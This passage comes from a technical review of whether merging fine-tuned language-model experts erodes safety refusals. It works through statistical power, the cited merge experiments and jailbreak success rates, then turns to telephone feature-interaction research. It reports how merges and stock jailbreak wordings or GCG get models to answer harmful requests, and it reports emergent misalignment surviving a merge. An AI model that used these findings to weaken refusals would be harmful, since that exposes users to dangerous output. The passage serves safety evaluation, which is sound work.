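requests per model, or 612 answers in total. With 50 requests per model, the chance of detecting the gap is only about 36%. Smaller gaps need many more requests, because halving the gap quadruples the number. At similar rates, a gap of 5 points would need about 1,100 requests per model.

Interactions are usually harder to detect than separate effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) shows that the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of the estimate of an average effect from the same data. Detecting an interaction half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times the sample. If the two are equally large, as they roughly are in the example, it takes 4 times the sample. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction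 half its size, and the interactions it does detect are overestimated more than threefold on average. A striking interaction from a small test of merged models is therefore probably an overestimate.

It is even harder to show no interaction in log-odds. With 400 requests per model, the 95% margin of error in the example is 0.93 either way, more than half of an adapter's own effect of 1.5. Most of this uncertainty comes from the base model, which is the safest. It gives only about seven harmful answers to 400 requests, so a few more or fewer would change its log-odds considerably. About 3,900 requests per model would reduce the margin of error to 0.3.

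These numbers assume that the requests are independent, but several phrasings of the same harmful request are not. On one reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true of this test and more requests could compensate for it, the team would need about 425 to 960 requests instead of 153. However, sending the same requests to all four models usually reduces the error, because the models tend to fail on the same requests.

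Miller also recommends using the model's next-token probabilities where possible, instead of sampling an answer and grading it, because this removes the noise from sampling. This method would suit refusal fairly well, since safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

### Testing for interaction in the next token

The most detailed application of the two-by-two test to merged language models uses these probabilities. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) merged pairs of experts, varying each expert's coefficient from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. This gives a 7-by-7 grid of 49 models per pair. In 36 of them, both coefficients are above zero. Each of these 36 merges has its own two-by-two test, which compares it with the base model and with each expert alone, with the same coefficient as in the merge.

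For every prompt, they recorded the logits, the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. Their prediction for a merge without interaction is

predicted logits = logits with A + logits with B − logits of the base

The predicted probability of each token is proportional to its probability under A times its probability under B, divided by its probability under the base model. If the only possible tokens were "refuse" and "answer", this would be the same as adding the two effects in log-odds.

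They then measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from the prediction, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. This measure compares two probability distributions with their average. It is 0 if they are identical and at most 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A pair of experts that barely changes the base model would always have a small divergence, so they divided by the total change:

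interaction ratio = average divergence of the merge from the prediction / average divergence of the merge from the base

Both averages cover all prompts and all 36 merges. If "refuse" and "answer" were the only possible tokens, the ratio for the full-strength merge would be 0% in the previous section's accumulation example and 74% in its interaction example.

Zhu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for mathematics, code, instruction following and safe responses, and later for summarisation and translation. They trained each adapter on 3,000 examples, repeating the training with three different random seeds. Before merging, they rescaled the task vectors to the same length, since a shorter vector might seem to interact less only because it changes the model less. They used 60 prompts of each kind. The main comparison is between code + safety and code + mathematics, which share a code expert.

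On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the interaction ratio on code prompts was 8.5% for code + safety and 2.5% for code + mathematics, a difference of 6.0 percentage points. On mathematics prompts, the ratios were 3.0% and 2.9%, a difference of 0.1 percentage points. These are differences in the interaction ratio, not the attack success rate. The table gives the difference for each model.

| Prompts | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, full fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B |
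|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |

All the differences on code and instruction prompts are clearly above zero, including those from the second model family and from full fine-tuning, so the low rank of the adapters cannot explain them. But the same merge can look additive on one kind of prompt and not on another, so a two-by-two test on harmful requests about chemistry might miss an interaction that affects requests about computer crime.

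Before training the summarisation and translation experts, Zhu and colleagues predicted that pairing either one with the safety or instructions expert would give a high interaction ratio, and that pairing either with the mathematics expert would give a low one. They compared each of the four predicted-high pairs with each of the two predicted-low pairs, and all eight comparisons came out as predicted when averaged over six kinds of prompts. But the pairs share experts, so only 12 assignments of the labels were possible, and even a perfect score has a p-value of 1/12, or 0.083. Only four of the eight predictions held on code prompts alone, and only three on mathematics prompts. Measures computed from the weights failed to predict the ratios of new pairs.

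A high ratio may just mean that two experts push the model a long way in the same direction. Merging a code expert with a random change of the same size gave a ratio of at most 0.5%, while merging two code experts from different training runs gave 9.3% on code prompts, higher than for code + safety. The researchers had expected the ratio for two code experts to be near zero, but the high value can be explained by the joint term AᵀHB. If B is nearly the same as A, this term is close to AᵀHA, which measures how far the effect of one change is from doubling when its strength doubles.

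The test is also valid only for plain addition. Merging with TIES changed the base model only 40 to 70% as much as plain addition would, but the divergence from the prediction was 1.4 to 7 times as large. The parts of A that TIES keeps depend partly on B, so the full expert A is no longer a component of the merge. An evaluator who ran an ordinary two-by-two test on such a merge would count the effect of this editing as interaction.

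### Why the prompt format changes the result

Zhu and colleagues also sent the same 60 code prompts from public benchmarks in three formats. The difference between code + safety and code + mathematics was 6.9 points when the prompts were plain text. It fell to 0.3 in the Alpaca template, the fixed wording they had put around each instruction when training the adapters. It was 12.5 in Qwen's own chat template, which they had not used in training, although they had predicted that this template would hide the difference too. They concluded that a merge can pass an evaluation in the training format and still have the same interference on other prompts.

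A companion study, *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026), offers a less alarming explanation for the fall to 0.3. The ratio fell because its denominator, the merge's average divergence from the base model, grew about thirteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.32. This divergence grew because each expert does what it learned to do in the training template. The divergence from the additive prediction did not shrink. For example, a joint effect of 0.002 would be 8% of 0.025 but only 0.6% of 0.32.

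The size of the interaction also depends on the number of experts. In the training template at full strength, Zhu measured a ratio of 0.3% for two experts, 20% for four and 82% for six. A team that tests only pairs in that template could badly underestimate the interaction in a larger merge.

For a safety test, the size of the joint effect matters more than its share of the total change, but an evaluator should report both. It also seems wise to run the test in every format users can send, including plain text if the model is available without a chat interface. Tests of finished answers were inconclusive. Zhu and colleagues ran the generated code on 164 problems from one benchmark and 378 from another, and computed the same four-model contrast from the share of problems solved. The difference between the two pairs was 4.1 points on the first benchmark, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 12.6,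 and −0.1 on the second. These results are compatible with no interaction and with a moderate one, as expected for samples of this size.

### Whether the joint effect does the damage

Even when a merge fails and has a high interaction ratio, the interaction may not be the cause. Zhu tested whether it was by removing the interaction while the merged model ran. At a given layer, the interaction is the merged model's activations minus those predicted by adding the experts' separate effects to the base model's activations. Subtracting it leaves the predicted activations.

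Zhu merged six adapters into Qwen2.5-1.5B, each at a coefficient of 1.5. The score on code tasks fell from 0.91 for the code expert alone to an average of 0.42. Removing the joint effect a few layers before the end of the network, at the final position of the prompt, left the score unchanged in all three training runs. Removing it at every position and at several late layers improved the score somewhat in one run and worsened it in the other two. Zhu also merged three adapters into the 7B model at a coefficient of 2, and there removing the joint effect recovered at most 4% of the lost score. But lowering the coefficients steadily restored performance. Zhu concludes that the separate changes cause the damage and that the joint effect only accompanies it.

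These merges seem to have failed mainly because separate effects accumulated. A software engineer would still call this a feature interaction because the failure appears only when the experts are combined, but a statistician would not, because the sum of the separate effects is enough to produce it. A statistical interaction also doesn't imply any mechanism, as Berrington de González and Cox point out about biology. The distinction is useful in practice because developers can in principle predict accumulation, but not interaction, from precise tests of the separate experts.

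The evidence for accumulation comes only from fairly extreme merges. Developers often use much lower coefficients, and the full-strength two-adapter merges that Zhu examined had lost almost no skill, so there was little damage to explain. The joint effect can also do harm. Doubling it reduced one six-adapter merge's code score from 0.40 to 0. When Zhu removed it at an early layer, the score recovered somewhat in two of three runs but fell in the third. "Additive" here means additive in late-layer activations, which is another choice of scale.

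A high ratio did not reliably indicate a bad merge. Among four methods for combining the same six adapters, TIES had both the highest ratio (93%) and the best code score (0.84), while DARE had a ratio of 67% and a score of 0.18. This reversal did not recur in the 7B model, but in that model's most damaged merges the ratio barely differed between methods.

Both studies used only three training runs per expert and models of at most 8 billion weights, which limits what they can show about safety. The interaction ratio also covers only the first token of an answer. When Zhu and colleagues measured whole reference answers instead, the difference on public mathematics prompts rose from 0.4 to 1.9 points, so the near-zero result there is partly due to measuring only one token.

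They also started from models without chat or safety training, so the experts had little built-in refusal to lose. Their public safety prompts included 30 unsafe requests, but they recorded only how the next-token probabilities combined, not whether the models complied. The interaction ratio cannot substitute for measuring compliance. It has no sign, so it can be high for a merge that refuses more often than predicted. It can also be zero for an unsafe merge, if each expert reduced the refusal margin by more than half.

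## What experiments on merged models have found

To show that safe experts can accidentally produce an unsafe merge, an experiment would need two ordinary experts that each pass a safety test and a merge of the two that fails it. An early study, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* by Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), reported that merging specialist models into a safety-trained model made that model less safe. A survey, *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024), describes this as a case of two safety-aligned models whose merge could compromise safety. However, the study's subtitle is "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", and Choudhary and colleagues describe its result as a misaligned model making a merge unsafe, as does *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* by Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026). If one of the models was unsafe to begin with, the study shows that unsafe behaviour can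 spread through merging, but not that safe experts can produce it.

The study also relied on Llama Guard, a judge that tends to overcount harmful answers, so it may overstate how far safety fell.

### What one unsafe expert does to a merge

Public hubs hold many models that someone has deliberately retrained or edited to refuse less. Ma and colleagues tested six such versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five answered between 42% and 68% of the harmful requests, but the sixth answered only 21%, about the same as the original model's 20%, so a public model's label cannot replace testing. Merging reduced the harmful behaviour but did not remove it. At a coefficient of 0.6, an expert that answered 63% of the harmful requests produced a merge that answered 47%, and one that answered 68% produced a merge that answered 62%.

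Zhou and Rodolà (2026) found in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* that how much of the behaviour survives also depends on what else is in the merge. They used adapters trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. These adapters also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. When they merged the medical adapter with a harmless one, each with a coefficient of ½, its broad misalignment fell to about 1% of its original level. When they merged it with the financial adapter instead, the merged model kept 95% of the two adapters' average level of misalignment on Qwen2.5-14B and 92% on Llama-3.1-8B.

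This looks like accumulation. The two adapters seem to push the model in the same direction, so two changes at half strength add up to roughly one at full strength. The financial adapter may account for part of the result on its own, because it loses its broad effect more slowly as its strength is reduced. A developer who tested only the medical adapter at half strength could have judged it nearly harmless. But both adapters are openly harmful at full strength, so an ordinary test of the experts would have excluded them.

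The bad medical advice faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. When the harmless partner had 40% of the weight, the Qwen merge kept 37% of the bad medical advice but only 10% of the broad misalignment. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, this gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 comparisons and never clearly reversed. A merge can therefore pass a general safety test and still give dangerous answers in one expert's field, so evaluators should include harmful requests from each expert's field.

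The unsafe model in a merge can also be one that never had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging safety-trained chat models with the pretrained models they came from. As the pretrained model's share grew, scores on a test of toxic text fell to about the pretrained model's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, so the merge seems to have affected what the model would write rather than its knowledge. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the pretrained model. This may be true for the world as a whole, but it would not reassure a developer whose users expect a safety-trained model.

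### One skill at a time

SkillSafe-Bench, by Ma and colleagues, is the largest controlled study. It covers 120 merges, one for each combination of three base models, two skills, four merging methods and five coefficients. The study tested each merge on the 400 HarmBench requests, using the two-judge rule described earlier. One skill was mathematics, and the other came from an "uncensored" model with its refusals removed, whose results appear in an earlier section.

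Each of the 120 merges adds a single task vector to the base model, so the benchmark never tests two experts together. Its results are best read as measurements of single experts at five strengths. This may also be why the four merging methods agreed to within 3.5 percentage points, since TIES has no conflicting signs to resolve when there is only one task vector.

The table gives the static attack success rates for the mathematics skill under plain addition, in percent.

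| Base model | Unmerged | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

Ma and colleagues found that errors by the judges largely explain why the mathematics skill appears to make Qwen and Llama safer. Most of the apparent drop in harm came from requests for copyrighted text. HarmBench's own check for these requests, which looks for word-for-word copying, found none in the answers of the base models or the mathematics merges that the researchers rechecked. The unmerged models had therefore not been causing this harm.

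Mistral became clearly less safe. At full strength, the mathematics expert answered 65.2% of the harmful requests, the same share as the uncensored expert. Mistral's safety training was weak from the start, so many requests probably had a small refusal margin that almost any change could eliminate. The mathematics expert is unsafe on its own, and a team that tested it before merging would have noticed, so this isn't a case of a safe expert making a merge unsafe.

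Harmless training data can also weaken refusal in better-protected models. An adapter trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, raised the rate on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 20% to 28%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the mathematics skill raised it from 8% to 14%. With 400 requests, sampling error would not easily explain either increase. A code adapter raised the rate on the 7B model from 20% to 24%, which could be chance.

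These small losses could accumulate in a merge. If the effects of the Alpaca and code adapters add up in log-odds, a merge of both at the same strengths would answer about 33% of the requests, compared with 20% for the base model. The two adapters answer 28% and 24% on their own, and whether a team would have called them safe depends on its threshold. The benchmark does not include this merge, although testing it would be informative and take little compute.

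### Weakness that was already in the base model

Ma and colleagues also ran adaptive tests on 50 of the requests. In one, they put each request into six publicly available stock jailbreak wordings and judged the answer that refused least. The next table compares the results with those of the static test, in percentages, for the mathematics skill at a coefficient of 0.6.

| Base model | Plain requests, unmerged | Plain requests, with mathematics | Jailbreak wordings, unmerged | Jailbreak wordings, with mathematics |
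|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 8 | – | 22–24 |

(The Llama range covers more than one mathematics merge.)

The mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B look about equally safe on plain requests. With the jailbreak wordings, the Qwen merges that had looked safe failed 66 to 76% of the time, and the Llama merges 22 to 24%. Gemma, the safest of the models on plain requests, failed 60% of the time. A low failure rate on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to how well a merge will resist someone trying to get around its refusals. Even a simple attack can work, since one of the six fixed wordings succeeded on 74% of the requests to one Qwen merge.

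The unmerged Qwen2.5-7B model already failed 76% of the time and the unmerged Gemma model 64%, so these failures should not be blamed on merging. On Qwen2.5-7B, the GCG attack succeeded on 28 to 38% of the requests with the mathematics merges, compared with 48% with the unmerged model. Ma and colleagues conclude that the merges often inherited the weakness from the base model. The one large increase in the table is on Qwen2.5-14B, from 54% to 70%, or eight more requests out of 50. Treating the two rates as independent gives a 95% interval for the increase of about −3 to 35 points.

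A developer should therefore run adaptive tests on the base model before testing any merge. If the base model fails, adding skills to it will probably not help, and the same result applies to every merge made from it.

Testing a merge requires more than one attack. On the Gemma merge, GCG succeeded on only 4% of requests, while the stock wordings succeeded on 60% of the same requests. On Phi-4-mini, GCG did better, with 32% against 14%. A longer search made little difference on Llama. With five times as many steps, GCG still succeeded on only 12% of requests for the mathematics merge, compared with 40% on Qwen2.5-7B.

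### Pairs of ordinary experts

There is less evidence on merges of two experts. The largest set comes from a baseline measurement by Zhe and colleagues. They took six safety-trained chat models and fine-tuned each on five ordinary datasets, two of general instructions, two of code and one of school mathematics. They then merged the five experts in every possible pair, which gives ten merges per base model and 60 in all. On plain harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520, the average attack success rates were

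| Base model | Average over ten merges |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1% |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 3% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B-chat | 4% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 4% |

The base models and the separate experts also had rates close to zero, so on average the safety of the parts carried over to these merges. An average of 4% could still come from one merge with a rate of 40% and nine with a rate of zero. The fine-tuning used a single pass through each dataset at a low learning rate, so the experts may have changed little from the base model.

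Failure rates near zero don't show how close a merged model is to becoming unsafe. Adding a third expert or using harder requests might produce failures that these tests gave no sign of.

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* also includes three ordinary pairs of models as a comparison for its manipulated ones. Each pair consists of a chat model and another instruction-tuned model from the same family. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that each model answered harmfully.

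| Family | Chat model | Second model | Merge of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 25.0 | 21.9 | 24.0 |

All three merged models performed similarly to the models they were made from. Only the Llama 3 merge did worse than both of its source models, giving 16 harmful answers compared with their 5 and 10, and chance could explain the difference between 16 and 10. The Llama 2 merge did better than both of its source models.

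The two models in each of these pairs started from the same pretrained model, which had no safety training, and each learned to refuse in its own later training. Refusal is therefore part of both task vectors, and adding them may reinforce it, whereas in the team's merge refusal comes mostly from the base model. The paper also gives no rate for the pretrained model, so there is no way to calculate an interaction contrast.

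### A merge that kept refusal and lost another safety skill

Choudhary and colleagues come closer to a full two-by-two test, because they report results for the base model, both experts and the merge. They tested each expert, one for refusal and one for grading harmful medical requests, at full strength but merged them at half strength. The table shows results, in percent, for the plain average of the two experts.

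| | Base | Grading expert | Refusal expert | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial requests refused | 28.7 | 0.8 | 88.0 | 81.1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 7.1 | 0.0 | 26.2 | 19.0 |
| Harm graded correctly | 0.3 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 12.7 |

The merge refused 81.1% of the adversarial requests, far more than one would expect from the experts. If halving each expert's coefficient also halved its effect on the log-odds of refusal, and the two effects added up, the merge would have refused only about 20%.

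This may not be an interaction, because the researchers did not test either expert alone at half strength. The refusal expert may keep most of its effect at that strength. The grading expert's low refusal rate also does not necessarily mean that it helped with harmful requests, since it was trained to give grades. At half strength, it may have stopped giving grades and behaved more like the base model.

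The other safety skill largely disappeared. The merge graded 12.7% of the requests correctly, below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing among the four grades. With TIES, accuracy fell to 0.6%. A team that used the merged model to screen medical requests would have lost the ability it relied on, even though the merge appeared safe on a refusal test. Some of that apparent safety comes from indiscriminate refusal, since the merge refuses 19% of harmless requests, compared with 7.1% for the base model.

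Whether merging helps or harms safety thus depends on what the component models contain and on what the evaluator measures. Merging can also be used deliberately to make a fine-tuned model safer. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), fine-tuning increased the number of harmful answers, and merging then reduced it in most categories.

### Whether a merge can create a new harmful ability

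Besides losing its refusals, a merged model might be dangerous because it can do something that neither expert could. Zhou and Rodolà tested a harmless version of this, with adapters that answer questions about another model's internal activations. They compared two adapters, each trained on one task, with a third trained on both. None of the adapters had trained for the test, which was to find a secret word that the other model had learned to hide.

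The jointly trained adapter found the word 23.7% of the time. Neither single-task adapter exceeded 9.5%, and the merges reached between 6.2% and 12.6%, depending on the method and the coefficients. On Qwen3-8B, the best weighted sum of the two single-task adapters could reproduce only 37% of the jointly trained adapter's weight change, measured by squared size. Neither single-task adapter had learned the rest of the change, so no choice of merge coefficients could supply it.

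This is mildly reassuring about new skills, though the evidence covers only one ability. It is less reassuring about refusal, because a merged model can stop refusing without learning anything new. The base model may already know how to answer a harmful request, and then weakening its refusals is enough.

### How strong the evidence for accidental failure is

There is no reasonable doubt that models that look safe on their own can become unsafe when merged. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* reports deliberately constructed merges that answered 72 to 85% of harmful requests, while the models they were made from answered 3 to 29%. Some of those models, however, already answered many more harmful requests than their unmodified originals.

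The evidence that merging causes unsafe behaviour by accident is much weaker. None of these experiments found two ordinary experts that each passed a safety test but clearly failed it once merged. Unsafe merges usually had a simpler explanation, such as an unsafe expert or a base model that was already easy to jailbreak. On present evidence, a merge of two lightly fine-tuned experts from a well-protected base model will usually still refuse plain harmful requests.

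However, the evidence is too limited to show that accidental failures are rare. Zhe and colleagues' baseline includes 30 merges from three Llama models, and the averages of 0 to 1% suggest that none failed. If none did, and the merges were a random sample of all similar merges, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10% (the 95% upper bound). The merges are less informative than a random sample because the ten for each base model are drawn from the same five experts, and all the experts had similar training. Ma and colleagues estimate that public hubs hold tens of thousands of merges, so even a 1% failure rate would mean hundreds of unsafe models.

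Developers also have reason to merge more than two experts. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tested merges of up to nine experts and found that merging five typically achieved 85% of the possible improvement, and merging six achieved 90%. Because losses accumulate, good results from merging pairs do not carry over to merges of this size.

Accumulated safety losses seem the more likely cause of an accidental failure. Some ordinary experts already measurably weaken refusal, and merging several of them at high coefficients on a weakly protected base model may be enough. Two experts that each leave refusal intact could still interact unexpectedly, but there is no clear example of this in ordinary merges. A two-by-two test of experts with small known safety losses, such as the Alpaca and code adapters, with equally thorough adaptive attacks on all four models, would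 settle more than any of the experiments above.

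## What telephone engineers learned about features that conflict

Computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, which first let telephone companies offer optional features, such as call forwarding and call waiting, on top of the basic call. Engineers have organised telephone software around such features ever since, as Zave explains in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999). Different developers wrote the features over many years and usually tested each one by itself. *About Feature Interaction*, a research overview, says the industry has recognised feature interaction as an important problem since the early 1980s. According to Zave, developers had no effective way to understand the interactions, which led to bugs, delays and cost overruns.

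### How two working features fail together

Suppose Bob subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding on busy. Carol calls him while he is talking to Alice, and his busy line triggers both features. Call waiting should play ringing to Carol instead of the busy tone, and play Bob a short tone to tell him he can put Alice on hold and answer. Call forwarding should send Carol's call to another number that Bob chose earlier, and Bob should hear nothing. The switch can't do both, so Bob loses one of the services he pays for. *Feature interaction*, a survey by Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), gives this as its first example. Testing either feature alone would not reveal the problem, because each works correctly without the other.

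In other cases, both features do what their specifications require and a subscriber is still worse off. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks all calls from Alice, and Bob forwards all his calls to Carol. When Alice calls Bob, the forwarding feature sends the call on to Carol and gives Bob's number as its source, because Bob is responsible for this part of the call. Bob's number is not on Carol's block list, so the blocking feature lets Alice's call through to Carol.

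Both features followed their own rules. The forwarding feature forwarded the call, and the blocking feature stops every call from a listed number. But Carol wanted to stop a person, and the blocking rule only does that if the source number identifies the caller.

A similar conflict affects outgoing calls. If Alice has a screening feature that blocks calls to Carol's number, she can still reach Carol by calling Bob, whose phone forwards to Carol. Kolberg and Magill (2002), in *A pragmatic approach to service interaction filtering between call control services*, call this a well-known example. Calder and colleagues note that such conflicts can be very hard to detect because the features may belong to different people and activate at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

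The same thing happens outside telephony. In another of Zave's examples, Bob e-mails Alice through an anonymous address, and a remailing service forwards her messages to his real one. Before a holiday, he turns on automatic replies. When Alice next writes, the automatic reply is sent from his real address, and she learns who he is.

### Definitions

Researchers define feature interaction in several ways. For Zave, it is any way in which features modify or influence another feature in determining how the whole system behaves. Keck and Kuehn (1998), in *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems*, use a narrower definition, in which a combination of services behaves differently from what one would expect from the single services. du Bousquet (1999), in *Feature Interaction Detection Using Testing and Model-Checking Experience Report*, gives a formal definition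 taken from earlier work. There is an interaction if

N ⊕ Fᵢ ⊨ Pᵢ for every feature i, but

N ⊕ F₁ ⊕ … ⊕ Fₙ ⊭ P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ

Here N is the basic telephone network, Fᵢ is a feature, and Pᵢ is the set of requirements for that feature. The symbol ⊕ stands for combining, ⊨ for "satisfies", ⊭ for "does not satisfy" and ∧ for "and". In words, each feature meets its requirements when it is the only one added to the network, but when all the features are present, at least one requirement fails.

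This is almost the same as a counterexample to the team's implication, with the base model as N, the task vectors as the features and the merging method as ⊕. The main difference is that each telephone feature has its own requirements, while the team wants every expert and the merged model to meet the same requirement of refusing harmful requests.

The formal definition counts a merge that fails by accumulation as an interaction, but Keck and Kuehn's doesn't if the separate losses were enough to predict the failure. This difference seldom mattered for telephone features, because most of them either act on a call or don't. The closest telephone equivalent to accumulation is competition for bandwidth, which Calder and colleagues describe as a crucial issue for multimedia services. For example, a connection might be able to carry either of two video services but not both at once.

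### Why features conflict

Zave lists eight common causes, three of which are especially relevant to merging. The first is that people have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them. For example, a caller may request an automatic callback to get through to someone who has turned on a feature that blocks calls.

A second cause is competition for a shared resource, such as a voice channel or even a button. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, describes the "flash", a brief press of the switch that normally ends a call. Depending on the context, it could mean "get a dial tone for a new call", "add a new person to this call", "switch to the call on hold" or "drop the last person added". Call waiting and three-way calling both relied on it. A subscriber with both features who was talking to one person while another waited might want to join the two calls, but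 the flash already meant "switch". The control software usually handled such conflicts by turning one feature off while the other was in use, and customers had to learn which features they could not use together.

The third cause is a broken assumption about the environment. Zave describes a conference service that calls Alice at a number with a "find me" feature. While this feature looks for her, it plays a recording that asks the caller to wait. The conference service's designers assumed that only a person would answer, so the service asks the recording for a PIN, gets none, and hangs up before Alice can reach the phone. Calder and colleagues describe a car with one feature that unlocks the doors after a collision so that passengers can get out, and another that keeps the car locked while it is parked. A thief who hits the front of the parked car can open it, because the first feature's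 designers assumed that a collision meant an accident with people inside.

### Deciding which interactions are wanted

Zave stresses that some interactions are useful, although most research treats them as faults. For example, engineers can give each feature that handles busy lines a priority and let the switch use only the one with the highest priority. A lower-priority feature then does not act on some calls where, by its own description, it should. This interaction is intended, and it lets engineers add a new feature without rewriting the old ones.

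The same behaviour can be right for one subscriber and wrong for another. Suppose Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and Alice is on holiday, a call for Alice should go on to Carol's phone, because that is where Bob is. But if Alice is borrowing Bob's office while he is away, and Carol is Bob's secretary, the call should ring in the office, where Alice is. The features and their settings are the same in both cases. A program that examined only the software could detect that the two forwarding features interact, but it could not determine whether the result is a fault.

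Gorse, Logrippo and Sincennes (2005), in *Formal detection of feature interactions with logic programming and LOTOS*, write that feature interaction has no universally accepted formal definition because whether something counts as an interaction may depend on what the user expected. Their method instead looks for symptoms, such as two features that respond to the same event with contradictory actions, and leaves the final decision to the designer.

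### Avoidance, detection and resolution

*Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (Cameron and Velthuijsen, 1993) divides work on the problem into three classes. Avoidance means designing a system so that unwanted interactions can't arise, for example by restricting how developers may connect features. Detection means finding the interactions that remain, and resolution means deciding what should happen when features conflict. The paper concludes that every approach available at the time was only a partial solution.

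A second division is between off-line methods, which examine features before they go into service, and on-line methods, which work in the running network. The difference matters most for resolving conflicts. An engineer who finds a conflict off-line has time to rewrite a specification, but an on-line system has to resolve it during the call. Many on-line systems therefore ended the call. Calder and colleagues think this may be reasonable, because a single call is cheap and a more sophisticated solution might confuse the callers just as much.

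### What the tools found and missed

The best evidence on detection comes from a 1998 contest. *Feature interaction detection contest of the Fifth International Workshop on Feature Interactions* (2000) reports that six entrants had five months to analyse ten features, then about two weeks to analyse two more. *A feature interaction benchmark for the first feature interaction detection contest* explains that they had to use automated tools and look for interactions between pairs of features. They analysed the features' requirements rather than finished products.

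Du Bousquet describes how the winning team wrote each feature as a small program that moves between states such as dialling, ringing and talking. The team connected these programs to a simulated network with four users. A test generator then produced random sequences of actions, leaving out impossible ones such as hanging up twice in a row. After each action, another program checked whether the network still met the features' requirements. The team tested 78 configurations of one or two features, each with five to ten requirements and about a million test cases.

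The tool reported 83 interactions, 14 of which the organisers considered invalid. It missed 19 on the organisers' list, so it found a little over three quarters of the listed interactions.

Most of the errors came from the requirements, not from the search. For example, a feature called Teen Line blocks outgoing calls during homework hours unless the caller enters a code. The team took this to mean that the subscriber should not be charged for any call during those hours. Forwarded calls broke that rule, but the organisers had not intended that rule. The team also missed conflicts over when a call ends. Hanging up ends a call with most features, but it may not with call waiting. The informal descriptions never mentioned when a call ends, so the team had written no requirement that the search could check.

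The team also tried model checking, which explores every state that a system can reach, on 12 pairs of features. Unlike testing, this can prove that a requirement always holds in the model. But it ran out of time or memory on four of the pairs, and found only six of the 12 interactions that testing had found in the same pairs. Even the simplest pairs had more than 2,000 states and 17,000 transitions.

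The results also depended on how the team combined the features. Suppose Alice has caller display and forwards her calls to Bob. When forwarding had priority, it suppressed the output of caller display on Alice's phone. When neither feature had priority, her phone displayed the caller's number even though the call was going to Bob, and the tool reported an interaction.

Other studies counted different things, as the next table shows, so their numbers can't be compared as error rates.

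| Study | Features | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griffeth | 8 | Interactions that engineers had already specified | 37, in 20 of the 28 pairs |
| du Bousquet | 12 | Violated requirements in a simulation | 83, of which 14 were not valid; 19 missed |
| Kolberg and Magill | 12 | Call situations in which two services might conflict | 95 of 1,026 |
| Gorse and colleagues | 9 | Conflicts between written requirements | 43 |

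Griffeth's figures suggest that interactions between common features are normal, since about 70% of the pairs had at least one. But a possible conflict often turns out to be harmless. Gorse and colleagues could test six of their nine features against a detailed model of a system that Mitel was designing. They found no real interactions among them, because Mitel's designers knew the features well and had already prevented the conflicts. Kawada, Shimokura and Ohta likewise report in *A Detection Method of Feature Interactions for Telecommunication Services* that many interactions detected in an international benchmark do not occur.

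Kolberg and Magill's method is a quick filter that selects cases for closer study. It missed no interactions, and all 95 cases involved behaviour that some users might find problematic. But they tested it on well-known services, so the result may not carry over to new ones. Calder and colleagues found that researchers across the field mostly tested their methods on interactions they already knew about, although entrants in two contests also found unexpected ones. We therefore know little about how many unknown interactions the methods would miss, which is what a developer of a new merge would most like to know.

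### Interactions that need three features

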